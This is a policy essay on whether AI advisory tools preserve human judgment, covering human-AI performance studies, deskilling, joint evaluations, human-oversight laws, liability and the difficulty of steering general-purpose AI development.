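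Suppose reviewers get 200 of the 1,000 provisional decisions wrong. After seeing the system's advice, they correct 120 of those errors but change 30 correct decisions to wrong ones. That leaves 110 errors, 90 fewer than before, and the supplier earns $90,000 for the month. Under the clause, the supplier earns more when its advice corrects errors and less when it misleads reviewers, who make every final decision.

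A supplier could satisfy this clause without improving anyone's judgment. It could preselect "approve" on the first screen and let reviewers record the provisional decision with one click. Busy reviewers would click through without reading the file, and provisional errors might rise to 350. If they then accepted every recommendation from a system that is wrong in 110 cases, there would be as many final errors as before. But the supplier would appear to have prevented 240 errors and would earn $240,000. The records would show two human decisions on every application, although nobody had examined the evidence.

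The agency could remove this incentive by asking reviewers to decide some randomly chosen applications without the system and using their error rate as the baseline. If they got 200 in 1,000 wrong, the supplier would earn $90,000 with either design. However, each 1,000 applications decided without the system would contain about 90 more mistakes. To distinguish reviewers who think carefully from those who approve everything, the agency would still have to plant plausible errors in the recommendations, as in the prize contest for nurses, and withhold payment if reviewers missed too many.

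Even a supplier acting in good faith does not control how much time reviewers have. A reviewer with 40 applications in an eight-hour day has 12 minutes for each. If the agency cuts its staff and her load rises to 160, she has three minutes for each and may accept the system's recommendation for lack of time. The contract would therefore have to limit the agency as well, for instance by capping the number of applications per reviewer. An agency that bought the system to save on salaries would have little reason to agree to that.

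## Whether people keep control when AI advises them

Taxes, grants and contracts might fill workplaces with tools that advise people, but workers could still end up approving whatever the software recommends. Much depends on how people respond to a machine's advice, which researchers have tested in hundreds of experiments.

### What people add to an AI's advice

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did a task alone, how well an AI system did it alone, and how well the two did it together. Most of the systems were older than today's generative AI and only predicted an answer, such as whether a review was fake. On average, people with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations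 lower than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a follow-up on generative AI, covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. AI raised people's scores by 0.53 standard deviations, enough to put an average person ahead of about 70 percent of people working without it. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people working with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. AI agents found and read the papers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some entries may be wrong. Results also varied widely between experiments. Still, both analyses found the same pattern, with two different generations of AI.

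In more than 95 percent of the human–AI systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision. Participants had formal authority, but their higher scores with AI advice do not show that they used their own judgment. In one of the experiments, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent of the time with advice from an AI that was right 73 percent of the time. They could have scored 73 percent without using any judgment by copying every recommendation.

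Each review is either fake or genuine, so overruling a correct recommendation always adds an error and overruling a wrong one removes one. People finished four percentage points behind the AI, so they must have overruled four more correct recommendations than wrong ones per 100 reviews.

The same researchers asked people to classify photographs of birds with help from an AI that was again right 73 percent of the time. People were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI, so they must have corrected at least 17 of its 27 errors in every 100 photographs. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own answer. Across all the experiments, people working with AI did better than the better of the two alone by 0.46 standard deviations when that was the people, and worse by 0.54 when it was the AI.

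### When a pair beats both of its members

Suppose a nurse and an AI system separately decide which of 100 patients need a specialist. The nurse is right in 80 cases and the AI in 90.

| Who is right | Cases |
|---|---|
| Both | 74 |
| Only the AI | 16 |
| Only the nurse | 6 |
| Neither | 4 |

The nurse and the AI disagree about 22 patients. If the nurse always defers to the AI, the pair gets 90 cases right. If she sticks to her own answer in half the disagreements where she is right and half of those where the AI is right, she corrects three of the AI's errors but overrules eight correct recommendations, and the pair gets 85 right. That is better than she would have done alone, but worse for her patients than if the AI had decided every case.

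In general, if p is the share of the six cases in which she rightly keeps her own answer, and q is the share of the 16 in which she wrongly keeps it, then

cases right = 90 + 6p − 16q

The pair beats the AI only if p is more than about 2.7 times q. For example, a nurse who holds firm in five of the six cases and in only one of the 16 gets 94 right.

The pair can do this well only because each has information the other lacks. If the nurse were never right when the AI was wrong, she could do no better than to defer every time, and if the AI were never right when she was wrong, its advice could not help her. She also has to recognize when to trust her own judgment over the AI's. *Toward Human AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* identifies this as the main bottleneck, because people's own accuracy matters less than sending them the decisions where they are needed and helping them catch the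 AI's mistakes.

Professionals find this difficult too. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists read some X-rays with no other information, some with an AI's predictions, some with the patient's clinical history and some with both. The AI, a 2019 image classifier trained on about 250,000 X-rays, did not use the clinical history. Many of the conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers judged accuracy by agreement with a panel of five experienced chest specialists.

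The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their estimates about 18 percent closer to its own, but did not make them more accurate on average. The advice helped when the AI predicted with high confidence that a disease was absent, and did harm when its prediction was uncertain. Bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference. Clinical history brought the radiologists' estimates 4 percent closer to the panel's verdict, so they had useful information that the AI lacked. An ideal combination of their estimates and the AI's would have been more accurate than 86 percent of the radiologists.

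Agarwal and colleagues attribute the lost benefit to two errors. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, and they treated its prediction as independent of what they had already seen. Their model can be written as

odds after advice = own odds × (strength of the AI's evidence)^b

where b is 1 for someone who gives the evidence its full weight. Suppose a radiologist starts with odds of disease of 1 to 4, then sees a shadow on the X-ray that multiplies the odds by 4. They are now even, a 50 percent chance. The AI detects the same shadow and reports a higher risk. That adds nothing new, so she should stay at 50 percent. If she counts it as fresh evidence but gives it only half weight (b = 0.5), she multiplies the odds by 2 and ends up at 67 percent. In the model, giving the AI too little weight wastes some of the benefit but never makes a diagnosis worse than it would have been without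 advice. Counting shared evidence twice can.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless training can correct these errors, most cases should go either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone. The AI would then replace human judgment for the patients assigned to it. A hospital could instead divide the work within each case, for example by having software measure a tumor while the radiologist decides what it means. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned separate subtasks in advance, too few for a clear result. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro and colleagues found that human-AI combinations with some division of labor did better, whether compared with people alone or with whichever of the two performs better alone. Experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways, so the approach is promising enough to test but not yet proven.

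### Whether people lose the skill to disagree

In the nurse example, the pair could get up to 96 cases right because the nurse was right about six of the patients the AI got wrong. If years of relying on the AI reduced those six to two, the limit would fall to 92. Skill loss therefore matters even if the AI is always available, because people need the skill to notice its mistakes.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomized trials with 1,222 people. AI help at first improved performance on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension, but when people then worked without it, they did significantly worse and were more likely to give up. Liu suggests that people who get instant answers come to expect them. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern for logic puzzles. People asked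 a simulated assistant for help more often when help cost less, and those who asked did worse once it was gone, though they may have been weaker at puzzles to begin with. How much independent reasoning they had done mattered more than how often they asked.

*Brainrot* (2026) describes a small study by Shen and Tamkin of 52 novice software engineers. Those with generative AI were worse at understanding concepts, reading code and finding bugs, especially if they used the AI passively. The group with AI also did not work significantly faster. Programmers need to be able to read code and find bugs to supervise an AI that writes code.

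The best-known evidence from experienced professionals comes from colonoscopy. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2025 study of doctors who had begun to use AI that looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. After AI became routine, the doctors found an adenoma in 22.4 percent of the procedures they did without it, down from 28.4 percent before. But the study included only 19 doctors, and the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection. If the doctors had lost much skill, the number of adenomas found per procedure and the detection of advanced growths would probably have fallen significantly too, but neither did. The study is a reason to monitor how well doctors perform without AI, but it does not establish that AI caused the decline.

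Better design may prevent some of the loss. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, August 2026) describes an experiment in which 704 people in the United Kingdom practiced fraction arithmetic and then took a test without help. During practice, most could ask for help from an assistant built on OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, which gave hints by default and full answers only on request. After each problem, some saw a short message about how they had used the assistant and what that meant for their practice. Others earned fewer points when they asked for more help.

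| Practice condition | Problems on which people asked for the full answer | Score on the test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with reduced points | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 64% |

Feedback roughly halved the odds that someone would ask for a full answer and raised the odds of a correct test answer by about 50 percent. Awarding points had no detectable effect, perhaps because the points were worth no money. People who practiced with AI and no feedback scored three points lower than people who practiced without AI, but that gap could be due to chance. The assistant may have done little harm because it started with hints. In an earlier experiment that Maier and colleagues describe, high-school students who practiced mathematics with unrestricted ChatGPT did worse on a later exam, but guardrails that limited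 full answers prevented the loss.

The experiment covered a single session of fraction problems, so its results may not hold over a career in medicine. But it suggests that a developer can influence how much thinking people do without taking away the AI or limiting what it can tell them. A feature like this costs little to add, but an employer that mainly wants faster work has no reason to pay for it.

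### Scoring people and AI together

Funders, buyers or regulators who want to reward tools that keep people thinking need a way to measure whether a tool does this. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, argue for "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI solve a task together. Chess players use "centaur" for a team of a person and a computer. The evaluator specifies who takes part, what the person and the AI can each see and do, and how to score the result.

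The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game* treats the team as a small production process:

Y = f(K, L)

Y is the team's performance, K is the amount of computing or text the AI uses, and L is the minutes the person spends. The evaluator reports how well the person and the AI each do alone, how well they do together, and how much an extra minute of the person's time improves the result.

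| | AI alone | With 5 minutes of a nurse's time | With 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool C | 92 right | 92 right | 92 right |
| Tool D | 85 right | 89 right | 94 right |

Tool C would win a test of the AI alone or a joint test that allowed five minutes, but Tool D would win a joint test that allowed ten. Each minute beyond five adds one correct decision with Tool D and none with Tool C, so Tool D makes the nurse's judgment more valuable. Whoever sets the time limit therefore has a lot of influence over which tool wins. A clinic whose nurses have only five minutes per patient would still do better with Tool C.

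But a high joint score does not show who makes the decisions. A centaur evaluation would show an enormous gain from collaboration for the Aviation Maintenance Automator, the hypothetical tool that makes all the decisions and directs a mechanic's every step. Alone, the software would score zero because it cannot turn a wrench, and an untrained worker would score close to zero, but together they might repair almost every aircraft. Extra minutes of the worker's time would also be valuable because repairs take time.

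*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader set of measures, including what people learn, whether they rely on the AI when they should, and their "sense of control and empowerment". These measures would help identify some bad designs. But a sense of control is an unreliable sign of actual control, since people can have it while approving everything and lack it while catching many errors.

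The radiology experiment suggests a more direct test. In a random half of cases, an evaluator could give the person relevant information that the AI lacks, then check whether the team's decisions change. Suppose a patient's history should change the decision in 30 cases out of 100. If the team changes it in 25, the person has real influence. If the team changes it in only two, the person is probably just approving the AI's recommendations. This test would measure only what people can do in a trial. At work, they might defer to the AI more, for example if a manager questions a nurse's decisions only when she departs from the software.

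The main obstacle to evaluating people and AI together is the time and money it takes. Researchers have to recruit people, pay them and get ethical approval, while a test of a model alone can run overnight. Fewer than a tenth of the comparisons in *AutoAnalysis* included the AI working alone, so most studies of collaboration cannot show whether the person made the result better or worse than the AI would have done alone. The Stanford lab is still preparing its own centaur evaluations.

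Kulveit and colleagues suggest using cheap tests of the model alone for early screening, simulated people for quick comparisons of designs, and real participants before deployment. They acknowledge that simulated people probably show too little bias and fatigue. Real reviewers stop reading files partly because of fatigue, so simulations would be especially unreliable for testing oversight.

### Laws that require a human decision

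A law can also require that a person make certain decisions. Unlike a purchasing requirement, it can cover private buyers as well as government agencies. It also closes the market to fully automated products, however cheap or accurate they are, which a modest tax does not do. Developers who want to sell in that market have to build something for a person to use.

Several US states have passed laws that reserve certain decisions for people. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect in January 2025, bars health insurers from letting AI deny, delay or reduce care on grounds of medical necessity. A doctor or another qualified health professional has to make that decision. Insurers can still automate approvals, so the law doesn't require human judgment for every decision. A 2025 Illinois law prohibits AI from making independent therapeutic decisions or conducting therapy with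 clients. Therapists may use it for administrative work, and they have to review and approve any treatment plan it drafts.

These laws create demand for software that helps doctors and therapists, but the software may only help them sign off faster, as at Cigna. An Arizona law, also from 2025, tries to prevent this by requiring an insurer's medical director to review each denial individually and exercise independent medical judgment. An insurer could still keep the reviews very short to save time, and to prove it, a regulator would need records of how the doctors worked.

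Article 14 of the EU's AI Act goes further, because it applies to the design of the product. Developers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, lending and public benefits, must build them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay alert to the risk of trusting it too much, disregard or reverse its decisions, and stop the system. A separate article requires the organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Companies that break these rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

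When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. If each reviewer independently catches 60 percent of false matches, together they miss 16 percent (0.4 × 0.4) instead of 40 percent. But if both trust the system for the same reason, they will tend to miss the same mistakes, and the second reviewer will add little.

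The Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed them to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028, for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. Developers who have started work on oversight features may finish them anyway, but the Act does not yet prevent them from selling systems without those features.

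Article 14 requires that an overseer be able to overrule the system, but it does not require evidence that overseers improve decisions. In the hotel-review experiment, participants could overrule every recommendation, and their interventions made the results worse.

### Whether oversight laws make matters worse

The strongest criticism of laws on human oversight of AI is that they can do harm while appearing to help. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms in government. He argues that people usually cannot provide this oversight. They follow bad recommendations and overrule good ones, and warnings or explanations do not reliably help.

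In Green's view, the policies then legitimize systems that governments should not use. Suppose an agency wants software that wrongly rejects one in ten applications for disability benefits. Few officials would let it decide alone, but it looks acceptable if a reviewer has to approve each rejection, even though the reviewer might catch only a few of the errors. When a rejected applicant complains, the agency can blame the reviewer, and the vendor can say that its product only gives advice. Spatola (2026) argues in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that US policymakers are making the same assumption as they adopt human review as the default safeguard for AI in government.

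The best reply is that people oversee some systems well, and the conditions for doing so are increasingly clear. Green himself discusses a counterexample from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where software scored the risk to children named in calls to a welfare hotline. A technical fault made some scores wrong, and staff were more likely to overrule those than the correct ones. They had their own information from the call and county records, much like the radiologists who could read a patient's history. If the law had let the software decide alone, nobody could have corrected its errors.

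A human decision-maker can also be valuable for reasons other than accuracy. An applicant can explain an unusual situation to a person, and a person can refuse to carry out an unjust rule. These benefits depend on the reviewer having the time and authority to listen, so they do not justify a nominal review.

Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency justify using one at all, present evidence that its planned form of oversight works, and submit both to public review. He does not conclude that agencies should remove people from decisions. His argument is convincing against laws that simply require a reviewer, but much weaker against laws that require proof that reviewers catch mistakes, since he asks for such proof himself. Laws that require proof would also give developers better incentives. A company would have a market for its system if it could show that benefits officers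 caught 60 percent of the system's errors, but not if they caught only 5 percent. Regulators would need joint evaluations to distinguish these cases. Where the AI alone is more accurate than the team, lawmakers could use the same evaluations to see how many extra errors result from leaving the decision to a person.

### How legal risk changes invention

The state laws are recent and Article 14 does not yet apply, so the best evidence that legal rules can redirect invention comes from lawsuits over medical devices. The risk of being sued could discourage new products by making them more expensive, or encourage companies to invent safer ones, and Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo have found both effects.

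A 2017 study of US states that reduced doctors' liability for malpractice found that patenting of medical devices fell in those states compared with others. A doctor who can be sued for a mistake has more reason to buy equipment that prevents it, so inventors earn more from such equipment when doctors' liability is greater. By the same reasoning, a radiologist who remains liable for a missed tumor should be willing to pay for AI that helps her find it.

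In *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (2019, an early version of a study published in 2022), Galasso and Luo found the opposite effect when liability risk fell on suppliers. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its products failed. Patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the plastic and had far more money. Implants were a tiny part of large chemical companies' business, and many of these companies stopped selling materials to any implant maker.

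Galasso and Luo compared patents on implants with patents on other medical devices. They excluded jaw and breast implants, where the lawsuits were concentrated, to measure the effect of the shortage of materials rather than the effect of the failed products. After 1990, patenting of other implants fell by 36 percent relative to other devices. It also fell relative to patenting by foreign companies, which could more easily buy materials elsewhere. The suppliers' own inventions were unaffected. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or making the implants, and implant patenting gradually recovered four to five years later.

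Companies that make AI advisers for hospitals often depend on a large developer's model the way implant makers depended on DuPont. If courts held that developer responsible for every misdiagnosis, it might forbid medical uses, and the small companies that build tools for doctors would lose their supplier. Galasso and Luo mention AI as a field where this could happen.

Lawsuits against manufacturers themselves do more limited damage. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. During a major lawsuit, which lasted about seven years on average, a company was about 40 percent less likely to apply for approval of a new device in the same category. Its applications recovered soon after the case ended, and its patenting did not slow. Devices introduced during and after the lawsuits were safer than earlier ones,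 so legal risk changed the kind of device companies developed as well as the number.

The effect of liability law on human control would depend on who pays when a person approves a bad AI recommendation. Suppose a diagnostic system makes a harmful error in one of every 2,000 cases, and each error costs $10,000. A developer liable for all these errors should expect to pay $5 per case. If the law shifts all the liability to the doctor who approves the diagnosis, the developer pays nothing. The developer can then escape liability by adding an "approve" button to an automated system, which produces the nominal review that Green warns about.

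If the developer remains liable for errors that doctors miss, it pays $4.50 per case when they catch 10 percent of errors and $2 when they catch 60 percent. It therefore saves $2.50 per case if a design that makes mistakes easier to see raises the catch rate that far. But it would save just as much by lowering the error rate from one in 2,000 to about one in 4,500 while doctors kept approving nearly everything and catching only 10 percent of errors, because the harm would fall by the same amount. Liability can push developers to make decisions safer, but it gives them no reason to prefer that a person makes those decisions rather than a machine.

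## Why general-purpose AI is harder to steer

Fuel taxes can favor electric cars because electric motors and combustion engines are clearly different products. Most of the evidence that policy can redirect invention comes from products like these. AI that complements people and AI that replaces them may not be separate in the same way. AI also differs from engines in who does the research, how fast products change and how easily buyers can switch to a foreign supplier.

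### One model in many products

Acemoglu and colleagues accept that pro-worker AI is a different way of using the same technology, not "a fundamentally distinct technology". They say Empowerment Companion, the assistant for custodial workers, differs from Amazon's Flex app in "intention rather than technology". A worker can learn from Empowerment Companion's records of finished jobs, but a manager could use the same records to decide whom to dismiss. In Colombia, the call-center company Teleperformance has used computer vision to watch employees who work from home, log them as "idle" and send screenshots to their managers.

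The US Patent Office shows how an employer's choices can matter more than the software. By June 2024, almost 80 percent of its examiners had used AI search features to look for earlier inventions. Suppose an examiner spends 20 hours on an application, eight of them searching, and the software cuts the search to two. The office could keep the total at 20 hours, giving the examiner 18 hours instead of 12 to judge whether the invention is new. Or it could allow only 14 hours per application and employ fewer examiners. Acemoglu and colleagues tentatively call the software pro-worker, but say it may simply save labor if examiners only do their existing work faster.

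A product can also complement one occupation while it replaces another. The Aviation Maintenance Automator would take decisions away from mechanics, but Acemoglu and colleagues expect it to make pilots and cabin crew more valuable by reducing their time on the ground. A tax office classifying the Automator would first have to decide which workers' judgment to consider.

Anthropic's usage data show how much the use of a general-purpose model varies. The company sorts conversations by whether people collaborate with its model, Claude, or delegate to it. Collaboration includes learning, working through a task in several steps and asking for feedback. The September 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Economic Index* reported that the share of conversations in which people delegated a complete task had risen from 27 to 39 percent. Collaboration then grew too, accounting for 52 percent of conversations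 in the Claude.ai chat product in November 2025 and 53 percent in February 2026, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. But the January 2026 edition of the *Index* found that automated use still dominated when customers connected their own software to Claude.

Both groups of customers can use the same models, so the difference must come mainly from which products they use and for what tasks. The categories are also a poor measure of who makes a decision. A student can go back and forth with Claude and still accept everything it suggests, and a lawyer can delegate a whole draft and then decide not to file it.

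If most of a tool's quality comes from a model that both kinds of AI share, policy has less to work with. Let s be the share of quality that comes from the common model. Then

quality ratio = (ratio of product-specific work)^(1 − s)

In an earlier example, a 20 percent subsidy raised the ratio of complementing to replacing technology by 44 percent. The same shift in product-specific work also raises the quality ratio by 44 percent if s is 0, but by only about 8 percent if s is 0.8. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why the results for cars may not carry over to general-purpose AI.

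This lack of separation most weakens taxes and subsidies for models and the computing that trains them, because these affect both products that complement human judgment and products that replace it. Policies can still target several other parts of an AI system.

| Part of the system | What a policy could encourage | How someone could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Training targets | Reward the model for improving a person's answer | The developer retrains the model |
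| Benchmarks | Score people and AI together | Developers ignore the score |
| Interface | Ask for the person's view before showing advice | The employer buys a different interface |
| Permissions | Let the system draft a decision but not issue it | The employer changes the settings |
| Deployment | Limit caseloads and let staff overrule the system | Managers discourage disagreement |

Training targets are the closest equivalent to engine design, but even they only partly separate AI that complements human judgment from AI that replaces it. A model that can tell when a nurse has missed a symptom can usually recognize the symptom without the nurse. The distinction is easier to make between interfaces. In the experiment with fraction problems, a short message changed how people used the assistant, although the model was the same.

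Permissions are probably the easiest part to inspect. An insurer can let software read claims but not deny them, and can log which account issued each denial. The log would not show whether the employee using that account had read the file, so permissions need to be combined with caseload limits and tests of whether reviewers catch mistakes. Purchasing contracts, insurance payments and oversight laws can set such conditions even when the same model also powers a fully automated product.

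### When AI does the research

A subsidy for AI that complements human judgment can slow the development of AI that replaces it by drawing researchers away from that work. This works only if those researchers are hard to replace, and AI may be making them easier to replace.

Between August and October 2026, METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

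The size of the acceleration is uncertain. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how it analyzed the benchmarks, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when the analysis included models from other companies. Most of the public evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

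Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling the overall pace of AI progress would take about ten times as much research labor, though she considers the figure very uncertain. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so they would have to improve two to three times as fast. Finding them takes both labor and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing does not change, the labor needed grows with the square of the speedup, to between four and nine times as much. Cotra raises this to about ten because new ideas become harder to find.

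Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this kind of reasoning gives AI too much credit. If AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had good reason to buy more computing for their experiments. He estimates that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half once the additional computing is counted. He uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

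progress ∝ labor^0.55 × computing^0.45

None of this work addresses whether policy can steer AI toward complementing people, but the formula helps show when a shortage of researchers would still matter. Suppose a subsidy leads half of the people working on AI that replaces people to leave, while the computing available to that field stays the same.

| Role of AI in the research | Research labor that remains | Pace of progress that remains |
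|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 68% |
| AI makes each person ten times as productive | 50% | 68% |
| AI agents do nine-tenths of the work independently | 95% | 97% |

If AI only makes people more productive, the subsidy works as well as before, because the field loses ten times as much work with each person who leaves. But if AI agents can work independently, the field hardly slows when half its people leave. The subsidy might still increase research on AI that complements human judgment, but it would no longer draw much effort away from AI that replaces it.

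Research at Anthropic in 2026 seems to fall between the last two rows. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Human attention had become the bottleneck, and even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

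The theory of induced innovation predicts that when attention becomes scarce, inventors will look for ways to save it. They could build tools that help people find the outputs that most need checking, or AI that checks the outputs itself. Anthropic's employees had begun to build tools for monitoring their agents, which suggests that some demand for AI that supports human judgment will arise without a subsidy, but does not show which kind of checking will be cheaper in a few years.

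Computing may be scarcer than researchers. In Greenblatt's formula, halving a field's computing cuts its pace to 73 percent of what it was, whoever does the research. A government could therefore offer free computing to teams that build tools to complement human judgment. But to draw effort away from AI that replaces human judgment, it would have to make computing scarcer or more expensive for the teams building that AI, and a developer can use the same experiment to improve both kinds of product. Tadepalli thinks his results favor regulations that restrict computing for research, but such restrictions would slow AI in general.

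Automated research could also, by itself, shift invention toward AI that replaces human judgment. Suppose a new version of any tool takes 20 days to design. A tool that decides claims can then be tested in a day against past decisions, but one that advises human assessors needs a 60-day trial with them. The developer can produce about 17 versions of the first tool a year and between four and five of the second. If AI cuts the design time to two days, the numbers become about 120 and six. The tool that replaces assessors gains far more, even though design time fell equally for both, because the trial with assessors still takes 60 days.

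Better testing could make up some of the difference. A public agency could keep a paid panel of nurses or claims assessors ready to try new tools. If the panel cut each trial to ten days, the developer could test about 30 versions of the adviser a year. Research grants for shared testing would therefore remain more effective than grants used only to hire scientists away from automation.

### Policy delays and model releases

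Inventors usually take years to respond to incentives. Vaccine trials increased about a year after policy changed. Hémous and colleagues allowed two years for wages to affect automation patents. More than half of energy inventors' response to higher prices came within five years.

AI developers release new models much more often. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 came out 84 days apart, according to figures in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). At that rate, a company would release eight or nine models during a two-year delay and more than 20 in five years.

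The range of work that AI can do may change greatly in that time. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates, using METR's data, that the length of tasks leading closed models can complete about half the time doubles every 5.5 months. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it. If the trend continued for two years, the length would increase about 20-fold, so a policy designed when models could handle a 12-hour task would start to affect research when they could handle about six weeks of full-time work. METR's assessment suggests that progress could be faster, although its results come from one company.

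Patent delays may overstate the problem for software, because an AI developer can change an interface or a permission in days, while a carmaker has to redesign parts and rebuild factories. The vaccine results suggest that speed also depends on the kind of change, since companies quickly adapted what they had but showed no detectable increase in earlier-stage research. Developers might likewise respond to a new insurance payment within months by adding a review screen to an existing model, but take years to learn how to make doctors better at spotting its errors.

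Delay does the most harm to policies that fix technical details in advance, such as a promise to buy AI advisers of a particular design. A standard for results would last longer. For example, a health service could pay for tools only if nurses using them catch at least 60 percent of plausible mistakes, whatever model the tools use.

Delay can also make temporary research subsidies less effective. When research is concentrating in a single field, a subsidy large enough to redirect it today may be too small if the law takes three years to pass. If wages fall quickly in the meantime, the economy could pass the point after which Korinek and Stiglitz expect redistribution to do more good than steering.

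### Foreign and downloadable models

A country with a large market can influence inventors abroad. Foreign machine makers responded to Germany's Hartz reforms, and Chinese or European AI developers might build tools for American nurses if US insurers paid for them. But if a country makes AI less attractive, its employers may simply buy it elsewhere.

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numerical values learned during training. Anyone with suitable computers can then download the model, run it privately and change it. Raschka compared these models with closed ones, which are available only through the developer's service or its partners. On December 3, 2026, the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 on an index of AI capabilities, while the best public closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. A closed model had first matched Kimi's score 93 days earlier.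 Amazon's Ergo, the best American downloadable model, was about six months behind the closed models.

These comparisons exclude private models and do not measure how well people work with each system. But a three-month delay would matter little to an insurer that only needed software good enough to process routine claims. Mozilla also found in September 2026 that the best downloadable model cost 60 percent as much as the leading closed one. It also found that US policymakers had debated banning downloadable models and decided against it.

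Suppose an insurer pays an AI company $1 to decide each claim with a closed model, but could use a downloadable model for $0.60. To get people to decide more claims, the government charges AI companies $0.50 for each automated decision, which raises the price of the closed service to $1.50. The insurer can avoid the charge by running the downloadable model on its own computers, so the policy changes the supplier but the decisions are still automated.

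The government could instead charge the insurer for each automated decision, whichever model it used. The two options would then cost $1.50 and $1.10, and switching models would no longer avoid the charge. Insurers are also easier to regulate than a foreign developer, because they need a license to sell insurance in the country. A regulator would still have to find out which decisions the software had made, and an insurer that ran the model privately would hold most of the records.

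Foreign competition weakens taxes on developers, limits on training and developer liability more than it weakens rules about use. California's law on insurance denials applies whether an insurer uses Claude, the Chinese model Kimi or a simple list of rules. Conditions on public payment work the same way. A hospital could download any model it liked, but a public insurer could refuse to pay an additional fee unless the hospital showed that a nurse had made the decision.

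National borders limit the effect of research on testing and interfaces less than they limit the effect of a tax. If a US grant pays for a better way to measure whether doctors catch AI errors, a Chinese developer can use the method without reducing its value to American hospitals. Some of the benefit would go to people who did not pay for the research, but the policy aims to get more developers to build tools that support human judgment.

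### Lobbying and relabeling

If governments pay more for AI that complements people, companies will want their products to qualify. Gans and Acemoglu and colleagues disagree about how to classify one planned product, which shows how much room companies would have to argue that theirs do. Acemoglu and colleagues describe an assistant that would study pupils' quiz answers and suggest how to group the pupils and what to teach each group. They consider it pro-worker because teachers would take on more sophisticated work and need new expertise. Gans points out that it could also allow more people to teach effectively. Under Acemoglu and colleagues' own definitions, it would then level expertise, which can reduce experienced teachers' pay.

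A company could use honest evidence to describe the same AI tool as complementing teachers' expertise or as reducing the need for it. If only pro-worker tools qualified for a tax credit, the company would stress in its application the new expertise that teachers needed, but it could still tell schools in its sales brochure that they could manage with less experienced teachers.

Usage statistics would be vulnerable too. PPC Land reports that automated use fell sharply among customers who connected their own software to Claude, but attributes the change to how workflows were classified. Suppose a tax credit required at least half of a model's conversations to be collaborative. A developer at 53 percent would lose the credit if its figure fell by four percentage points. It could protect the credit by making the model ask three times during each task whether to continue. The conversations would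 look more collaborative, although users had only given permission.

Tax credits and subsidies that depend on a product's label are therefore the easiest to exploit. A general cut in labor taxes avoids this problem, and independent tests of people's decisions are harder to manipulate than a label.

Oversight laws have a different weakness, because the professionals whose work they protect have an interest in how lawmakers write them. Acemoglu and colleagues report that the American Medical Association has for decades resisted giving nurse practitioners more authority, although they can do many tasks that once only doctors could do. The researchers expect such conflicts to worsen as AI helps less specialized workers compete with experts.

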